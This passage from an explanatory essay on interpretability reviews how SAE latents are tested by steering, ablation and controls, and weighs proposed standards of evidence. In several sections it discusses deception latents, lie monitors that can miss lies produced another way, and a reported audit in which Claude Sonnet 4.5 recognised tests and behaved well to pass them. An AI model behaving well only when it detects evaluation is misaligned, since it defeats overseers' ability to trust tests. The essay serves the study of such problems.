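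The most useful result for judging latents is that detection and steering scores were only weakly related. The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than any other method in the table. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. A latent that reliably signals a concept therefore does not necessarily make the model express it. In the terms used for spike-sorted units, a correct boundary around a latent is weak evidence that the model uses it.

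Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, increasing the strength made the concept appear more often at first, then less often. Overstimulation would produce both results.

### Which latents steer well

SAEs may have scored poorly partly because of their labels, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge are often about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by relabelling the latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active mostly on posts with a given tag. They dropped tags with too few posts and latents with a low output score, a measure from Arad and colleagues that is meant to predict how well a latent steers. They kept the 50 best matches in each forum.

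They then clamped these latents in Gemma-2-9B at 20 strengths between 100 and 575 and chose the best strength for each latent. With labels from several of the forums, the latents scored about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. This was far better than the original SAE result but still worse than prompting. Steering came close to prompting when only the presence of the concept counted.

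This shows that some latents steer much better than the average in AxBench suggests. But the comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and forum topics may be easier. Prompting also improved with the new labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the labels' simplicity. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the same topics. The results also cover only the 50 best matches in each forum, so it is unknown how many of the SAE's roughly 131,000 latents would steer equally well.

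Surprisingly, the output score made only a modest difference. Latents chosen only for being active on the right posts also had the expected effect when clamped. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where better detection did not improve steering. The two studies differ in their concepts, how they chose strengths and how strictly they selected latents, so it is not clear which difference explains the apparent conflict.

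If clamping a latent makes the model write about baseball, the latent's direction promotes baseball. But the latent may also respond to cricket, or miss half of all baseball texts, and neither error would lower its steering score. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage", but they go too far when they argue that a successful experiment can confirm that a label is right and not an accident of the dataset.

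### Activations the model never produces

Even a moderate intervention can create activations that the model would never produce on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why with a simple case. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. An intervention that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate's value occurs naturally.

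Grant and colleagues then measured the problem in trained models for three kinds of intervention: shifting activations along an average difference, replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping parts found by distributed alignment search. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other. The SAE's reconstruction had this effect even without steering.

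They stress that such a shift is not always harmful. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix that maps a direction to zero, moving along that direction does not change what the layer computes. The shift is harmful when it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. That pathway might produce exactly the behaviour the researcher predicted, which would seem to confirm the hypothesis. It might also change the model's behaviour on inputs the researcher did not test.

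For example, suppose a latent's activation never exceeds 3 on ordinary text, and each unit of activation raises the score of one word by 1. Suppose a later neuron switches on only when the latent exceeds 5, and then adds 10 to the score for each further unit. Clamping the latent at 30 raises the score by 30 directly and by another 250 through the neuron, so almost 90% of the measured effect comes from a neuron that normally plays no part in the behaviour. Clamping the latent at 3 would have measured only the direct effect, because the neuron would have stayed off.

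Researchers are looking for ways to keep interventions within the natural range. Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls altered activations towards natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this reduced the shift without making the intervention less accurate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along the curved surface on which natural ones lie. If a model arranges the months in a circle, a path around the circle from January to July passes through February, March and the other months between them, whereas a straight line passes through the centre, where there is no month. An SAE latent has one fixed direction, so changing a single latent cannot move activations along such a curved path.

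### Self-repair

Ablation has the opposite problem when other parts of the model make up for the loss. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the songbird result with experiments in which Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated attention heads, which move information between positions. Later components partly compensated for the missing head, by an amount that varied from input to input. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

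One cause is that language models rescale their activations to a standard size before using them. Suppose two components write vectors of length 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, and both make the same answer more likely. The combined vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the contributions into 0.6 and 0.8, a total of 1.4. If a researcher ablates the first component, rescaling raises the second's contribution from 0.8 to 1, so the total falls by only 0.4, even though the first component had been contributing 0.6.

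Other components may also become active only when the usual one fails, as one eye-movement region can take over from the other. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a latent. Researchers can check by ablating the likely substitutes at the same time. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the movement was due, so each half could evidently restore the other.

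The songbird recovered as its neurons adjusted over hours and days, while a model's weights stay fixed and any self-repair happens within a single run. Waiting therefore will not separate a permissive latent from an instructive one. A researcher could retrain the model briefly with the latent ablated, but if the behaviour came back, the model might have learned it anew during retraining.

### Perturbation checks in circuit tracing

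Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning what it does. They recommend establishing a role by predicting which later quantities should change and which should not. Circuit tracing suits this well because an attribution graph already provides such predictions.

In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the prompt about Dallas gave a graph much like the one for Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California latents from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is much better evidence than the Golden Gate demonstration, because the graph predicted a particular new answer and the model could produce it only if the rest of its reasoning still worked. An intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to make it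 answer "Sacramento".

The doses are a weakness. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments in this line of work multiplied latents' activations by up to 15. Large multiples may be necessary if the chosen latents carry only part of the information about Texas, but they also make hidden pathways more likely. Reporting the effect at several doses, including the normal one, would show whether the result depends on activations outside the natural range.

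### A dissociation table for two latents

Suppose an SAE has one latent labelled "French" and another labelled "past tense". A researcher writes 1,000 prompts that the model should continue in French and 1,000 English prompts that call for a past-tense verb. The researcher ablates each latent by setting its activation to zero on every word, so the change is never larger than the latent's normal contribution.

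As a control for each latent, the researcher subtracts 100 random directions of the same length, one at a time, at the same words. The results in the table are invented and show the percentage of prompts that the model continues correctly.

| Intervention | French | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 90 |
| Ablate "French" latent | 62 | 88 |
| Random directions, same size as "French" | 93 | 89 |
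| Ablate "past tense" latent | 94 | 58 |
| Random directions, same size as "past tense" | 94 | 87 |

Compared with its random controls, ablating the "French" latent lowers the French score by 31 points and the past-tense score by 1. Ablating the "past tense" latent lowers the past-tense score by 29 points and the French score by 0. Neither task difficulty nor intervention size can explain this double dissociation. If none of the 100 random directions lowers the matching score as much as the latent does, the p-value for each of the two large effects is 1/101, or about 0.01.

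The researcher should then test stimulation, for example by raising the "French" latent on English prompts to the median value it has on French text. If the model begins to switch to French at that dose, and does so more often at the latent's 95th percentile, activating the latent within its normal range is probably sufficient to cause the switch. If nothing happens until the dose reaches five times the latent's maximum, the result provides little evidence about how the model normally works.

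Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat because they are nearly perpendicular to everything the model represents, so they may have little effect on later layers. A harder test would use other latents that are active on the same prompts, with their contributions scaled to the same size. The test prompts must also be different from those used to choose the latents. Searching thousands of latents for a pair that gives a neat table, and then publishing that table, would repeat the mistake of the brain scanning studies that selected and tested voxels on the same data.

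### What an effect leaves open

Perturbation is a far better test of use in models than in brains. A researcher can change one latent by an exact amount, leave everything else at that point in the model untouched, and run the same input with and without the change. In a living brain, even a well-aimed spot of light affects tissue around its target. Abdeladim and colleagues measured an effective width of 23 to 38 micrometres, and under one set of conditions only 70% of the targeted cells clearly responded. Researchers also cannot repeat the same moment in an animal. The tests in the table above would take about 400,000 short runs, which is practical for a small model, but a neuroscientist could not give a mouse 200 control lesions.

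But intervening precisely on a latent does not show that its interpretation is correct. Suppose a behaviour depends on activity along a direction w. For small changes, pushing activations by an amount α along a latent's direction d changes the behaviour by roughly α times the cosine similarity of d and w. If d is 60 degrees away from w, the similarity is 0.5, so doubling α gives the same effect as the original push along w. When researchers can choose α freely, a steering experiment can hardly distinguish this latent from one aligned with w. This helps explain why SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points could edit facts about as well as ordinary SAEs.

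A latent that mixes two features will pass for the same reason, as long as one of them affects the behaviour. A dissociation table would reveal the mixture only if the researcher happened to include a behaviour that depends on the other feature. The "French" latent in the example might instead respond to accented letters or to Romance languages in general. Testing it on Spanish and on French text without accents would help, but each test rules out only one alternative.

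The choice of prompts also limits the conclusion. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an intervention that makes a model refuse harmful requests on the test prompts but may not work against a new method of bypassing the model's safeguards. They also cite cases in which ablating a set of components suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the explanation of those components did not hold on different text.

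Perturbation is therefore the right way to test whether a model uses a latent's direction, provided that the size of the perturbation is within the latent's natural range and the controls are hard enough. Near-miss inputs and measures of sensitivity are more informative about which inputs the feature covers, which perturbation tests poorly.

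## Proposed standards, and whether features need to be real

No single test can establish that a latent exists in the model, has the right label and affects the output, so researchers have begun to propose general standards of evidence for interpretability. Of three proposals from 2026, one is a series of questions, one grades the evidence, and one limits how researchers may word their claims.

The easiest way to compare them is to apply all three to the same announcement. Suppose a team reports a latent labelled "deception", with these imaginary results:

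- The latent is active on 90% of new passages that contain a lie and on 5% of random passages.
- On prompts that tempt the model to lie, it lies 40% of the time. Ablating the latent lowers this to 22%, while removing random directions of the same size barely changes it.
- Clamping the latent at ten times its normal maximum makes the model lie in nearly every answer.

The team trained only one SAE and did not test the latent on sarcasm or fiction.

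### Questions drawn from neuroscience

Hu and colleagues base their principles on problems that neuroscientists have faced for decades. They number the principles from zero because the first applies to all the others.

| Principle | Question about the "deception" latent |
|---|---|
| 0. Results depend on how researchers measure | Do other prompts and other ways of ablating give the same drop? |
| 1. The unit of explanation is a hypothesis | Is one latent the right unit, or does the model spread deception over many? |
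| 2. A model may not use all the information it holds | Does the latent affect whether the model lies? |
| 3. An effect does not reveal a role | What does the latent do when the model lies? |
| 4. Separate roles do not make a mechanism | What activates the latent, and which later components read it? |
| 5. Some parts of an explanation are more stable than others | What stays the same with other seeds, prompts and models? |

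The ablation result shows that the model uses the latent, but it is consistent with at least two roles. The latent might carry the model's own plan to say something false, or it might detect lies in any text the model processes. If it carries a plan, it should become active before the model writes the lie, and ablating it should make the model give the true answer. If it detects lies, it should also be active when a user quotes someone else's lie, and ablating it should make the model worse at spotting lies. Hu and colleagues want researchers to derive competing predictions like these, including predictions about what should not change.

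The principle about units comes from the history of research on perception. Neuroscientists first tried to use single selective cells, such as those that respond to faces, to explain how the brain represents objects. They later turned to codes spread over many cells, and then to how the activity of a whole population changes over time. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from the population after leaving out the individually selective neurons. The team could run a similar test by subtracting the latent's contribution and training a classifier to detect lies from what remains. If the classifier works about as well as before, the latent is at most one part of how the model represents lies.

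Hu and colleagues describe their principles as a cycle that researchers repeat, not a checklist, and accept that one study may cover only some of them. This is realistic, but it gives a reviewer no way to decide when a team has done enough.

### A grade for the evidence

Mechanistic Validity, a website with no named authors, offers a framework that does give a verdict. It was designed for claims about circuits, and it divides the evidence into five kinds of validity:

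- Construct validity, from philosophy of science, concerns whether "deception" is a coherent thing to claim and what result would count against it.
- Internal validity, from neuroscience, covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity.
- External validity, from pharmacology, covers how the effect changes with the dose and whether there are side effects.
- Measurement validity concerns whether the method gives the same result twice.
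- Interpretive validity concerns whether the label goes further than the evidence.

A claim is only as strong as the weakest of its five kinds of validity. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* grades claims, from lowest to highest, as proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated or validated. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates SAE features as weak on all five kinds of validity and places them, as a class, between "proposed" and "causally suggestive". Most latents are only "proposed", and the few that reappear across seeds and respond to steering come close to "causally suggestive".

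The "deception" latent would probably count as causally suggestive. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2*, this grade requires evidence of necessity, a measured effect and a stated level at which the claim applies. A claim loses the grade if random controls have the same effect.

To reach the next grade, the team would have to show sufficiency, specificity, consistency and reliability. The clamping result is poor evidence of sufficiency because the latent was clamped to such a high value. For specificity, the case study suggests testing whether the latent stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, and whether steering it also affects fluency or factual accuracy. The team would also have to rule out more ordinary labels, such as "formal language with negation".

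This is the most practical of the three proposals, because the team would know which experiments to run next. But the grade for SAE features as a class is partly out of date, because the case study lists no comparisons between SAEs and other methods and no systematic measurement across seeds, and researchers have now done some of both. Little of that work concerned abstract labels like "deception", so a low grade still seems fair for most individual latents.

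Mechanistic Validity's grades are ordered inconsistently: *The Five Validity Types* puts "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", the reverse of the order in *Verdict Anatomy*. The grades also leave out some latents. One with good steering results but no ablation fits neither of the two lowest grades, because the first is for claims without any intervention and the second requires ablation.

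No published paper has reached the top grade, according to the same page. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* treats the lower grades as real findings and discourages researchers from inflating them.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. The lowest rung is association, or what occurs together. The second is intervention, or what happens on average when somebody changes something. The highest is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one.

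Joshi and colleagues also require the evidence to rule out other answers on the same rung. Together, the two requirements limit what the team may claim about its latent.

| Claim | What it requires | Does the team have it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The latent is active on text that contains lies" | Association | Yes |
| "Ablating the latent makes the model lie less on these prompts" | Intervention | Yes |
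| "Without the latent, the model would have told the truth here" | A counterfactual about one answer | Not yet |
| "This latent is how the model represents deception" | Specificity, transfer to new text and grounds for excluding other explanations | No |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactuals very hard to verify. That seems too pessimistic for a single latent, because researchers can ablate it and rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers. This would show whether the model's original answer depended on the latent, but not whether the latent represents deception.

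Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording went beyond the evidence. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method had established. This figure is rough because language models did much of the annotation. When seven models classified the same claims with fixed instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. The models' agreement about the strength of the wording also fell below the threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

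Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The annotation guide puts the verb "encodes" on the highest rung, while the checklist for authors puts it on the lowest. "The model encodes deception" would therefore be an overclaim under the guide but acceptable under the checklist. Describing the experiment without using the verb would be safer.

Other proposals focus on what researchers disclose, and when. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want authors to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud (2026) proposes that researchers register a prediction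 before they generate the test data, which would stop the "deception" team from choosing favourable prompts afterwards.

None of the three main proposals sets numerical limits like those the International Brain Laboratory uses for its recordings. With enough prompts, a drop in lying from 40% to 38% could be as statistically secure as a drop to 22%, and researchers would still have to decide whether the smaller drop matters. Nobody knows whether claims that meet these standards hold up better than other claims. Researchers could find out by grading claims about synthetic data.

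### The case for real features

How much evidence a latent needs also depends on what a feature is supposed to be. Realists hold that models contain features whether or not anyone trains an SAE, so a good method should recover those features and no others. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

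The best argument for realism concerns safety claims about what a model will never do. Paulo and Belrose recount that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. A merely useful list cannot support such a claim. If a model has two ways of producing a lie and the SAE has a latent for only one, a monitor based on that latent could pass every test and still miss lies produced the other way.

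Realists also expect knowledge of the true mechanism to be more reliable when conditions change. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes this argument to Leo Gao, who sees the search for complete circuits as a long-term bet. For example, a monitor that detects the model's actual plan to deceive should work on new topics, while one that relies on hesitant wording will fail as soon as the model lies fluently.

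Pragmatists reply that nobody is close to having a complete list of a model's real features. SAEs trained with different random seeds find different latents, and an incomplete list could not prove that a model will never lie, even if every feature on it were real. Pragmatists also note that researchers can test directly whether a monitor works on new topics without first settling what its latent is.

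### The case for useful features

Pragmatists hold that a decomposition only has to help people predict or control a model, and they judge it by how well it does on tasks that weren't used to build it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) make this case on behalf of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their strongest argument is that researchers easily fool themselves without such tests.

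They give their own work as an example. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged progress mainly by reconstruction and sparsity, which revealed little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built on a few latents to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things, but were good at finding the unexpected, such as a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

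Nanda and colleagues also describe an audit in which Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to show that the direction was one of the model's true features. SAEs did no better than simpler ways of finding a direction.

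Claims of practical success still need controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false findings if it has no null model. In an audit like this one, the null model could be the effect of subtracting random directions.

The main realist reply is that success on a test task means little unless it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. Joshi and colleagues make this point about identifiability, and Nanda and colleagues give an example themselves. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception entirely.

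Pragmatists can answer with harder and more varied tests, which are enough when developers can test a method under the conditions in which they will use it. But if a future model lied more skilfully than any model available for testing, developers would have to rely partly on evidence about what the latent represents. The realists therefore have the better argument for the cases that worry safety researchers most.

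Joshi and colleagues offer a middle ground, suggesting that different tasks need different degrees of uniqueness. Classifying text as honest or deceptive only requires latents that keep the two kinds separable, however the SAE divides up the space. Steering requires the right subspace, and editing one piece of knowledge requires the right individual element. They compare alternative sets of latents to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry with different numbers. On this view, researchers can be realists about the structure that all good decompositions share without believing that any particular latent is real.

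### What the laboratories say now

The laboratories that developed SAEs have become more pragmatic. Nanda and colleagues say Google DeepMind has made SAE research a lower priority because the method did not seem useful enough to justify so much investment. They recommend SAEs for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for, but prefer to build a dataset when there is a clear concept to study.

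Anthropic had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year its interpretability team shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The shift happened partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because Anthropic increasingly has to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved. Anthropic still uses SAEs, and a June post in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool".

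Neither laboratory has concluded that features are unreal. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot rule out that more ambitious goals would be achievable with enough time. They disagree with researchers like Gao mostly about what to work on now, and someone who firmly believes features are real could still agree with Nanda and colleagues.

### Whether cell types are natural kinds

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about whether cell types are natural kinds or convenient divisions of a continuum. A natural kind is a group that exists whether or not anyone classifies it, and whose members share many properties for a common reason. Gold is the usual example. Weeds are not a natural kind, because they are just plants that somebody does not want. If cell types are natural kinds, a classification of them can be wrong, whereas convenient divisions can only be more or less useful.

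The best evidence for natural kinds is that sorting retinal ganglion cells by genes, structure or physiology produces matching groups. That match would be a strange coincidence if researchers had imposed the boundaries themselves. It also has a plausible common cause, since genes that regulate other genes can give a cell many of its properties at once.

The cortex is better evidence for the other side, because the types within a family of neurons often shade into one another.

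Defenders of natural kinds can rightly reply that separate processes may still produce such a continuum. If so, measurements of the cells alone cannot show where one type ends and the next begins. Researchers would need evidence about the processes themselves, such as how the cells develop.

The closest thing a latent has to a common cause may be how later layers use it. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a latent that is active on the Golden Gate Bridge, other suspension bridges and orange paint. If the same later components use the latent in the same way in all three cases, the model probably treats them as one group. If not, the latent may group them only because they often occur together in the training text.

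Schlegel and colleagues accept a fly neuron type only if it reappears in other brains. People can use this rule without agreeing on whether types are real. Realists can treat recurrence as evidence that the type exists, and pragmatists can value it because labels based on it will also apply to the next brain studied.

### Which checks each side needs

The two sides need many of the same checks, although sometimes for different reasons.

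| Check | To show that a feature is real | To show that a latent is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer tests | Essential, to show that the method finds true features | Helpful for choosing a method |
| Agreement between runs and methods | Essential, though shared errors remain possible | Needed if people will retrain the SAE |
| Replication in other models | Needed for claims about models in general | Needed before using the result on another model |
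| Null controls | Essential | Essential |
| Near-miss inputs | Essential, to check the label | Essential, to find false alarms |
| Perturbation at normal doses | Needed to show that the model uses the feature | Needed for control, but not for monitoring |
| New tasks, compared with simpler methods | Helpful | Essential |

A pragmatist could therefore use the "deception" latent as a monitor without showing that the model relies on it or that another SAE would find it. The latent would have to not activate on sarcasm and fiction, detect kinds of lies that the team had not used to select it, and outperform an ordinary linear probe, which SAE latents failed to do on average in AxBench.

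Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour are harder to place on one side. Their purpose is practical, but according to Lindsey they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators who blame an incident on a "deception" latent need to know that the label is right and that the latent affected that action. A good average score on other tasks is not enough to show this, so they also need near-miss tests and a rerun of the incident with the latent ablated.
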